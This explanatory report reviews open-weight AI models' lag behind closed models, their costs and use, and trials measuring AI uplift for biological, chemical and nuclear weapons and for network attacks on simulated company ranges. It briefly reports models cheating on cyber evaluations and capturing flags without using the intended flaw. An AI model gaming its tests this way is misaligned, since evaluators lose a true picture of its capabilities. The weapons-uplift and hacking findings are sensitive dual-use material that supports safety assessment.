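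Release dates also hide part of the gap, because developers often finish a model long before releasing it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release. AISI's results, however, may overstate the gap, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

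It's harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimates of the lag in hacking fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch's average for general capability rose by a month. Cloutier and colleagues suggest that the gap moves in cycles, which would fit both findings. In their account, a leading laboratory opens a gap with a new kind of model, rivals work out how it did so, and the gap closes until the next advance. By their measure, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, then 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2. They infer that catching up takes half as long in each era as in the one before. Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, especially since Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of models and benchmarks was partly subjective. But if the gap does move in cycles, any average will depend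 on which part of a cycle it covers.

### The jumps of spring 2026

A lag measures the age of the closed model that open-weight models have just matched, so it may not reliably predict when they will match today's best closed model. AISI gives this warning about its own result. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. GLM-5.2 had matched a model from February, before those advances, so its result can't be used to predict when another open-weight model will match them.

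Adding AISI's four to seven months to April would give a date between August and November 2026. The evidence from those months is mixed. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. In a separate test of writing exploits, it never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about half of them. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind in this field.

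GLM-5.3 followed in August. If Barry's six-to-seven-month lag is counted from its launch, it had reached the level of early 2026 but was still short of the April models. In November the testing company Vals reported a much narrower gap, according to The Geek's Russian-language article *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed an average of 73 per cent of the tasks in two simulated networks, compared with 81 per cent for Daybreak, a model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. Two tests from one company, reported second-hand, aren't conclusive, but they suggest that on some kinds of attack open-weight models lagged by roughly seven months, as the older figures would have implied.

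For an attacker, the distance to the frontier matters less than whether a model is good enough for the job. The research firm RedMonk makes a similar point about ordinary business use, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, from the Japanese technology site @IT. RedMonk takes the closed models of November 2025 as one marker of practical usefulness and thinks open-weight models reached that level between April and July 2026. Once open-weight models pass such a threshold, an advance at the frontier lengthens the lag but doesn't reduce what people who already have the weights can do.

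### What it costs to run a model

AISI found that the open-weight models were cheaper, but by very different margins. A run of 100 million tokens in the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared the models in pairs, using short tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much.

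These are the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so it may have paid different amounts. People who run a model on their own machines pay for chips and electricity instead. The per-task comparison also leaves out every task on which the cheaper model sometimes failed, and failed runs add to the cost of each success. A model that completes an attack in one attempt out of ten needs ten runs per success on average, while one that completes seven in ten needs about 1.4. A lower price doesn't help if the weaker model never completes the attack. In this example, it costs less per success only if each run costs less than a seventh as much, which is true of V4-Pro but not of GLM-5.2.

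The figures also cover only the cost of running the model, not the full cost of an attack. AISI's networks have no defenders watching them, and the models start with some access inside. A real attacker has to get in, stay hidden and make use of what they find, and may need to pay people for each part of the work. The Vals figures are also for the model alone. In those tests, a simulated attack cost $2 to $3 in tokens with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol.

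Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, includes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Users had not yet received the fixes as updates. The exploits were cheap compared with hiring a specialist for weeks, but an attacker would still have to find a victim and a way to reach them.

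Prices per token can also stay flat while models improve. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the same prices for GLM-5.3, the more capable successor. Defenders pay these prices too, and they have to check all their systems.

### Who uses open-weight models

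The best evidence of use comes from companies that pass requests on to models or host the models themselves. One of these, OpenRouter, gives customers access to many models through one connection. Chinese models accounted for 4.5 per cent of the tokens that businesses used on OpenRouter in early 2025 and 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026. These numbers come from a report by the Swiss Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which RedMonk quotes and @IT repeats.

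The figure may not represent AI use as a whole, because OpenRouter attracts customers who like to switch between models, often to save money. It leaves out, for example, a bank with its own contract with OpenAI or Anthropic. It also counts tokens rather than users, and one busy coding agent may use more tokens than a whole office of people asking questions. Some Chinese models are not open-weight, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which is offered only through an API. But RedMonk finds that nearly all of the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, so the two categories overlap heavily.

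Fireworks, an American company that hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. Cloutier and colleagues put this at twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The two figures are from different months and leave out ChatGPT, but they show that open-weight models are not mainly for hobbyists. The European bank Revolut, for example, switched 2,000 engineers from American coding tools to Chinese open-weight models and reports a 90 per cent cut in coding costs, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. The article also cites a Capgemini survey in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight AI over the following year.

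These measurements show that models cross borders in large numbers, but they show very little about where the models end up. A count by the developer's nationality can show that Chinese models have customers abroad, but not how many of those customers are in Kenya or Brazil. Download counts are also a poor measure of use, because an automated system may download the same file every time it restarts, while a single download may serve an entire ministry or never be used.

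The largest gap in the data is use on private hardware. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could detect people using Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development partly because their requests passed through its own system. If they had run downloaded weights on their own hardware, the model's developer would not have seen their requests. Usage figures therefore undercount use of open-weight models, and they probably miss people who want to conceal what they are doing more often than other users.

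### How close to "instantly"

Small AI models spread around the world almost instantly. The strongest open-weight models take longer, and some arithmetic gives a rough idea of the delay.

According to TechInformed, Moonshot says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model's weights. The memory needed to hold a model is the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes. Storing parameters at lower precision saves memory but can reduce the model's quality. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with one byte per parameter, apparently the precision Z.ai uses for its own customers. The table shows this calculation for Kimi K3 at three levels of precision, assuming data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, the size of Nvidia's H200, and gaming cards with 32 gigabytes.

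| Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | Data-centre chips | Gaming cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 terabytes | 40 | 175 |
| 1 | 2.8 terabytes | 20 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 terabytes | 10 | 44 |

These are minimums, since the model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and more chips make it faster. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, about three times the middle figure.

At one byte per parameter, downloading Kimi K3 would take a little over six hours on a connection of one gigabit per second, and about two and a half days on one a tenth as fast. Hardware is a bigger obstacle than download time, but mostly for individuals. If a data-centre chip rents for $3 an hour, an assumed round figure, 20 chips cost $60 an hour and 64 cost about $190. A criminal group that makes money from extortion could afford that, and so could almost any government. A company that rents out bare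 chips also sees less of what its customers do than a company hosting a model can.

Developers also add a short delay by launching a model before they publish its weights. Z.ai planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks after launch. RedMonk finds that this delay is getting longer across the industry, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than for safety reviews.

People without access to a data centre have to wait for smaller models to improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. If that still holds, a gaming computer could run something comparable to Mythos Preview by about April 2027. However, the finding is more than a year old and rests on benchmark scores. It may not apply to long hacking operations, which even much larger open-weight models have tended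 to stall partway through.

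## Trials and tests of whether AI makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build

Someone who has downloaded a capable AI model still has to turn its answers into a working weapon. Most of the evidence on how much the model would help comes from biology, where researchers have run trials with human participants. Much less has been published on chemical weapons. For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is obtaining fissile material, which software cannot supply.

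### Where a model can help

A weapons effort has several broad stages: wanting the weapon, learning how to make it, obtaining materials and equipment, doing the practical work and delivering the result to a target. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) report a year of surveys, interviews and a workshop with specialists, who assessed how AI might affect each stage over the next five to ten years. Bajema and Zarka reason that AI can act directly only on things people have already turned into data or handed over to machines. For example, AI can analyse a pathogen's genome because the genome can be stored as a computer file, but enriching uranium is an industrial process, so a model can at most advise the people who run the plant.

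A chatbot can help most with knowledge. According to *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025), OpenAI examined GPT-4 in 2023 and considered the main danger to be its ability to find public but obscure information and explain it to non-experts. A chatbot can help less with materials, because a supplier still has to sell them. It can advise on practical work and correct mistakes, but a person has to carry out the advice. Bajema and Zarka add that a group that has the dangerous material still faces technical problems in delivering it. They also warn against treating capability as intent. A better chatbot doesn't make a group want to kill indiscriminately, though some who had dismissed the idea as hopeless might reconsider if it became easier.

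An attacker has to get through every stage, so help with one stage can only remove the risk of failing at that stage. Suppose a group has an 80 per cent chance of learning what it needs without AI. A perfect adviser would raise that to 100 per cent, which increases the group's overall chance of success by a quarter if the other stages stay as hard. For a group that starts with a 5 per cent chance of learning what it needs, the same adviser could increase the overall chance of success twentyfold. This is one reason most trials recruit novices.

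### Planning exercises and developers' thresholds

The first trials tested planning, which needs no laboratory. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at the American research organisation RAND in which 15 small teams played attackers and drew up plans. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot. The plans of the two groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64 per cent of the time. RAND concluded that the models available at the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack. With 15 teams, however, the study could have detected only a large effect, and Walsh (2024) cautioned that it was too limited to give a definitive answer but could guide better research.

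*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists similar trials by Anthropic (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts showed no significant uplift. To test the next generation of models, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons, some with the internet alone and some with a Claude model whose safeguards it had switched off. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those of the internet group, and plans written with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The Opus plans also contained fewer errors that the expert graders considered important, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026).

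Developers generally set two thresholds for AI help with weapons of mass destruction. A model crosses the lower one if its help would let people with basic scientific training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it would help experts create something new and more dangerous. After the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic activated a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, which includes automatic systems that check requests and answers. It did so as a precaution because it could no longer safely rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific knowledge make such weapons. It had not determined that the model had crossed the lower threshold.

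In September 2026, Último Segundo reported Anthropic's view that within a year its models had approached or passed specialists on some potentially dangerous topics in biology. The models still could not do research on their own at a specialist's level. This limit matters for the higher threshold, because inventing a new weapon would take research as well as correct answers.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

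Building a weapon takes more than a good plan, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people in a physical laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI models behind chatbots.) Active Site, which ran the trial, describes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet.

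The participants worked on five tasks that used a harmless virus to model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. They were told the goal of each task but not the method. They had to work without a teacher and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, but they could try again as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

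Hong and colleagues registered completion of the three core tasks in advance as their main measure. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

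So few people finished that the trial could not distinguish between these possibilities. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12 and 27 per cent. At the actual rates, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only about 36 per cent of the time.

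The AI group had better results on the smaller measures. In that group, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored over the whole trial, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group succeeded.

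To get more from these partial results, Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. It assumes that AI's effect differs between tasks but is similar enough for the results of one to inform the estimates for the others, and it allows for differences in participants' ability. The model estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, the true multiplier has a 95 per cent chance of lying in that range and an 85.5 per cent chance of being above one. The range includes no effect and a reduced chance of success.

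The interval is wide because few participants finished the harder tasks and a prediction about a new task has to allow for differences between tasks. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the test they had registered. The interval is most useful for its upper end, which implies that models from mid-2025 probably didn't triple a novice's chance of success at an average task.

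The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, could not study the tasks at home and may have been poor at using the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

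### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

One common interpretation of the trial was that the models had enough knowledge to help, but the novices lacked the manual skill for the laboratory work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) checked this against the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, looking at a task in which participants had to assemble pieces of DNA. Before any laboratory work, participants had to pick the right pieces from a list. They could do this step entirely on a computer, and a model should have been most useful there.

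Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly, although many had requested both right and wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21 per cent of those who started the practical work with a sound plan if there were 56 of them, or 41 per cent if there were only 29.

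Incorrect advice was therefore part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift, because they found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. The 41 per cent is an upper limit, because people who saw through bad advice may also have been more careful workers, and correcting the advice for everyone else might not have brought them to the same rate.

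There appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial of similar size, with 157 participants, that ran until January 2026, but it tested hacking. The best laboratory evidence on biology therefore concerns models more than a year old.

### Novices at a computer

AI made a much larger difference in a trial done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices had up to 13 hours for some of the problems. Those with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also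 had results from experts without AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

Novices with AI still got most of the problems wrong. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the trial, puts their accuracy at about 17 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for novices without AI. Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the published ratio of 4.16 probably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and questions.

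The comparison with experts is also less fair than it seems, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Some of the novices had experience in testing language models. A few found published answers to questions in two of the sets. Zhang and colleagues then stopped data collection early for one set and told participants not to look up answers to the other.

The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. A user can lower the score by asking a vague question or overruling a correct answer. Safeguards did little to hinder participants, 89.6 per cent of whom reported little difficulty in getting information that could be misused.

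AI had a similar effect on written work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a study in which non-experts wrote instructions for a virology experiment. The odds of a workable result were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the AI group would have.

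| Trial | Task | AI models | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Plan an attack | Early chatbots | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Plan how to acquire a weapon | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times as high |
| AISI | Write laboratory instructions | Models up to October 2025 | 4.7 times the odds of a workable text |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solve biology problems on a computer | Mostly mid-2025 | 4.16 times as accurate |
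| Hong and colleagues | Do laboratory work | Mid-2025 | 5.2 per cent finished, compared with 6.6 per cent |

AI helps people substantially with written tasks, but its effect on physical results is small or uncertain. The early RAND study is the exception, probably because it used weaker models and few teams.

### Why models can score so high and help so little

AI models have outscored experts on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, on which people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models overtook the biologists in 2024 and by 2025 scored about 60 per cent higher than them. The best models scored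 almost 90 per cent higher than experts on questions about failed experiments.

These are relative figures. A score 60 per cent above 38 is about 61, so even the best model missed roughly two in five biology questions. AISI designed the questions to be hard. It grades the troubleshooting answers with other AI models, a method it is still trying to validate.

High scores on such tests are compatible with the result of Hong's trial. The tests measure whether a model can answer clear questions written by someone who knows the subject, while a laboratory trial measures what a beginner gets done. As an invented example, suppose a model gives correct advice nine times out of ten when the question is good, but a beginner asks a good question only half the time and follows correct advice properly only half the time. The beginner would then get one decision right about 23 per cent of the time (0.9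 × 0.5 × 0.5), and three such decisions in a row about 1 per cent of the time.

Models' performance also depends on the kind of question. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test based on real laboratory procedures, finds that models do comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence but worse when the answer depends on an expert's sense of which approach is most likely to work.

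This suggests that complete beginners may not gain the most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues saw no sign that previous experience changed the effect of AI. But they recruited only people with little experience, so their trial provides almost no evidence about whether AI would help a trained biologist work in an unfamiliar specialty.

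### Tacit knowledge and Aum Shinrikyo

Sceptics have long argued that a lack of written knowledge was never the main barrier to biological weapons. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people gain by doing and struggle to put into words. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made this argument in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. In this view, a model trained on text can reproduce what scientists wrote down but not the habits and judgement that made their experiments work.

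The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. It had plenty of money, its own facilities and members with scientific degrees. Its biological attacks caused no known deaths, but it did make a nerve agent, which its members released on the Tokyo underground in 1995. That attack killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the sect had hoped, and injured thousands.

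Aum Shinrikyo's failures show that money and scientific degrees were not enough, but they don't show that a lack of practical skill was the cause. The sect also made poor technical choices and worked in secrecy, without outside colleagues who might have spotted the errors. A good AI model might help such a group by reviewing its plans and pointing out mistakes. The sect did kill people with a chemical weapon, so chemical weapons were easier for it than biological ones.

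Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, that learning to carry out a documented procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose a problem nobody has described takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. As evidence that ordinary people can acquire these, they cite the about 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an international genetic engineering competition each year.

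Degrees and competitions involve teachers, so they are weak evidence about someone working alone. Hong's trial is better evidence, and it supports both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks without a teacher, although Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. But only about one in 15 of that group completed all three core tasks. Having to get every step in a sequence right is a much stronger barrier than having to learn basic skills, which may be a weak one.

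Models can now also help people during laboratory work, for example when a user sends a photograph of a failed experiment and asks what went wrong. AISI found that models first outperformed experts on questions of this kind in mid-2025. In AISI's unpublished studies, novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, or persistent people may both ask more questions and finish more experiments. In Hong's trial, heavier users did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, possibly because beginners learn more from watching someone do the work than from reading an explanation.

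OpenAI worked with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio to have GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory method over several rounds of real experiments. The model proposed changes, analysed the results and proposed further changes. This is evidence that a model can learn from physical experiments and make useful suggestions to professionals, but it does not show that a model can train a beginner to carry out the experiments.

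### Open-weight models and specialised biological models

Developers have published very few biological evaluations of open-weight models, even though nobody can reverse the spread of these models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is one of the few exceptions, and covers tests for biological and chemical weapons before the release of Beam, an American open-weight model. The trials of Hong and Zhang relied mainly on closed models.

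Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or deflects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests. That figure applies to the model as released, before anyone removes its trained refusals. Early research suggests that leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work better, but AISI considers it unclear how precisely that can be done. For comparison, AISI's specialists needed ten minutes to get past one closed model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to get past those of another released six months later.

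By April 2026 the best open-weight model had passed GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in Hong's trial, on a general index of capability. If models' biological ability has risen with their general ability, which few public tests have checked, anyone can now probably download a model about as helpful as those the participants used. The trial's results are somewhat reassuring about that level of help, but they don't cover the models that will be free to download next year.

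Many biologists worry more about specialised models trained on DNA and protein data than about chatbots. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, calls the effect of current chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited", according to Enikos' *New York Times* summary, but expects this to change as specialised models improve. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used two such models to design complete virus genomes. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses, all of them types that infect bacteria and not people. Skilled scientists built and tested the viruses, so the result is relevant to the higher threshold of helping experts make something new, but hardly relevant to whether AI helps novices.

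Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, bought materials for one or carried out unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous pathogen.

### Chemical weapons

The best-known experiment on chemical weapons used a program for discovering medicines, not a chatbot. The program normally rejected molecules that it predicted to be toxic. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had set it to favour them instead. In six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, a figure that still appears in the headline of MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). Some of them were known chemical weapons, which suggests that the predictions had some basis.

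The researchers did not make any of the molecules. A predicted poison may be harmless, impossible to produce or too unstable to store, and a list of candidates does not include instructions for making or delivering them. A lack of poisonous molecules has never been the main obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo used a substance that chemists had known for decades, but had trouble producing and delivering it. New molecules might matter more to a government with a chemical industry, since they could be missing from the lists that inspectors and customs officers use.

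Bajema and Zarka describe AI's effect on chemical weapons as incremental gains, a view based on specialists' judgement rather than trials. Most of the trials with people listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* cover only biology, and none is a chemistry equivalent of Hong's trial. AISI's tests show that models have extensive chemistry knowledge, but how much this would help a person with ordinary equipment is largely unmeasured.

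### Nuclear weapons

Knowledge stopped being the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon long before AI. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists, who had no access to secret documents, to design a bomb from published sources. They produced a credible design in less than three years. But they could not have produced the fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. That requires a large industrial plant, specialised equipment and usually the resources of a state, while stealing the material means getting past guards and inspectors.

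An AI model does little to make nuclear weapons easier for a terrorist group to build. It could save time for a government that already has engineers and a nuclear industry, for example by improving the design of components or the running of a plant. Bajema and Zarka describe the likely effect as greater efficiency rather than wider access. They mention that 3D printing guided by AI might make specialised parts easier to produce. This would weaken controls on the sale of those parts, but a weapon would still require uranium or plutonium.

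AI may have more effect on whether others notice a secret programme. Pan and Cheng describe tools that the United States is developing to detect hidden production of fissile material, spot illicit purchases and follow research that could serve a weapons programme. Two American laboratories are building a model to find anomalies in data from plants that process spent nuclear fuel, to warn international inspectors that someone may be diverting material. Software can also search surveillance footage and check large numbers of shipping records against lists of controlled goods.

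The same abilities could help a government hide its work, for instance by producing convincing false paperwork for a purchase. Models that run on a buyer's own computers make this harder to detect. Pan and Cheng are more hopeful about detection, but most of their examples are projects still under development, with no measured success yet.

Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms, because illicit shipments are rare. Suppose ten of a million shipments are illicit, and a program catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. Inspectors would then face about 10,000 false alarms, or more than 1,100 for each illicit shipment found.

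## Tests of how well AI models attack computer networks

Researchers can test hacking more completely than weapon-making, because an attack on a computer network takes place entirely on computers. They can build an imitation of a company's network, direct a model to attack it and record how far it gets. Narrower tests include short tasks that each check one skill, and exploit benchmarks, which give a model a known software flaw and measure how close it comes to a working attack.

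### Short tasks and exploit benchmarks

Many short tasks use the format of capture-the-flag security contests. The testers hide text in a vulnerable system, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks of this kind before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

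AISI also converts its results into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the time horizon of the best models doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above that trend, but AISI can't tell how far, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. The horizons are rough estimates, since AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest.

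ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well AI models can exploit 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. According to TechInformed, it grades 16 kinds of progress, from reaching the flawed code to running any program the attacker chooses. A model can therefore score fairly well without completing an exploit.

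GLM-5.3's results varied widely between tests. In Z.ai's own tests it scored 54.4 per cent, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Anthropic counted only complete exploits and found 50 in 410 attempts, or about one in eight. Mythos Preview completed 56 in the same number of attempts, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That difference is small enough to be chance, so on this one measure an open-weight model from August had caught up with a closed model from April. Both companies had reason to welcome a high figure, since Z.ai was selling the model and Anthropic, a competitor, was arguing that its release was dangerous.

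A model can capture a flag without using the skill the test was designed to measure. noze's *GLM-5.3* cites a measurement in which models used the intended flaw for between 36.4 and 83.1 per cent of the flags they captured, depending on the model. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations in July 2026, which makes high scores harder to interpret. Tests can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI points out that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar on several benchmarks partly because both were near the maximum score, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

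### The simulated company

A real intruder has to combine many skills over hours or days, so AISI built the simulated company network that it used to compare GLM-5.2 with closed models. This cyber range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In the main tests, each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

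Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in April 2026. In May, AISI tested a newer version, which completed it in six out of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it three times. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the range. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it on average, according to AISI's chart.

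| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Best American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

AISI found that GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stopped making progress. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

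Small differences in a model's reliability at each step make a large difference to its chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model passed each one with probability *p*, its chance of finishing would be *p*<sup>32</sup>. A model that finished one attempt in ten would have a *p* of about 93 per cent, and one that finished six in ten would have a *p* of about 98 per cent, a difference of only five percentage points. Real steps are not equally hard, as GLM-5.2's stall shows, but the arithmetic helps explain why complete attacks could appear so suddenly in April after years without any.

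In a much larger set of tests, frontier models were again much better at the early break-ins than at moving from one section of a network to the next. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes the system behind these tests, in which AI agents automatically built 1,148 ranges with 287 different chains of attack. AISI had only two ranges in May, both built by experts.

These results come from AISI ranges that have no human defenders or intrusion-detection software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. A mistake that sets off an alarm at step 3 might end an attack on a well-defended company, but on the range it only uses up tokens. The designers also make sure that the range can be completed. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems after someone has given it access. However, the models were still making progress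 when they reached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker with more money might get further.

Researchers have started to add active defenses to these tests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes ranges in which one AI agent attacks and another defends, and the attacker receives no map of the network. AISI is also working on ranges with monitoring and incident response. Until such tests are common, published completion rates are better evidence of how models perform against neglected networks than against guarded ones.

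### A simulated industrial plant

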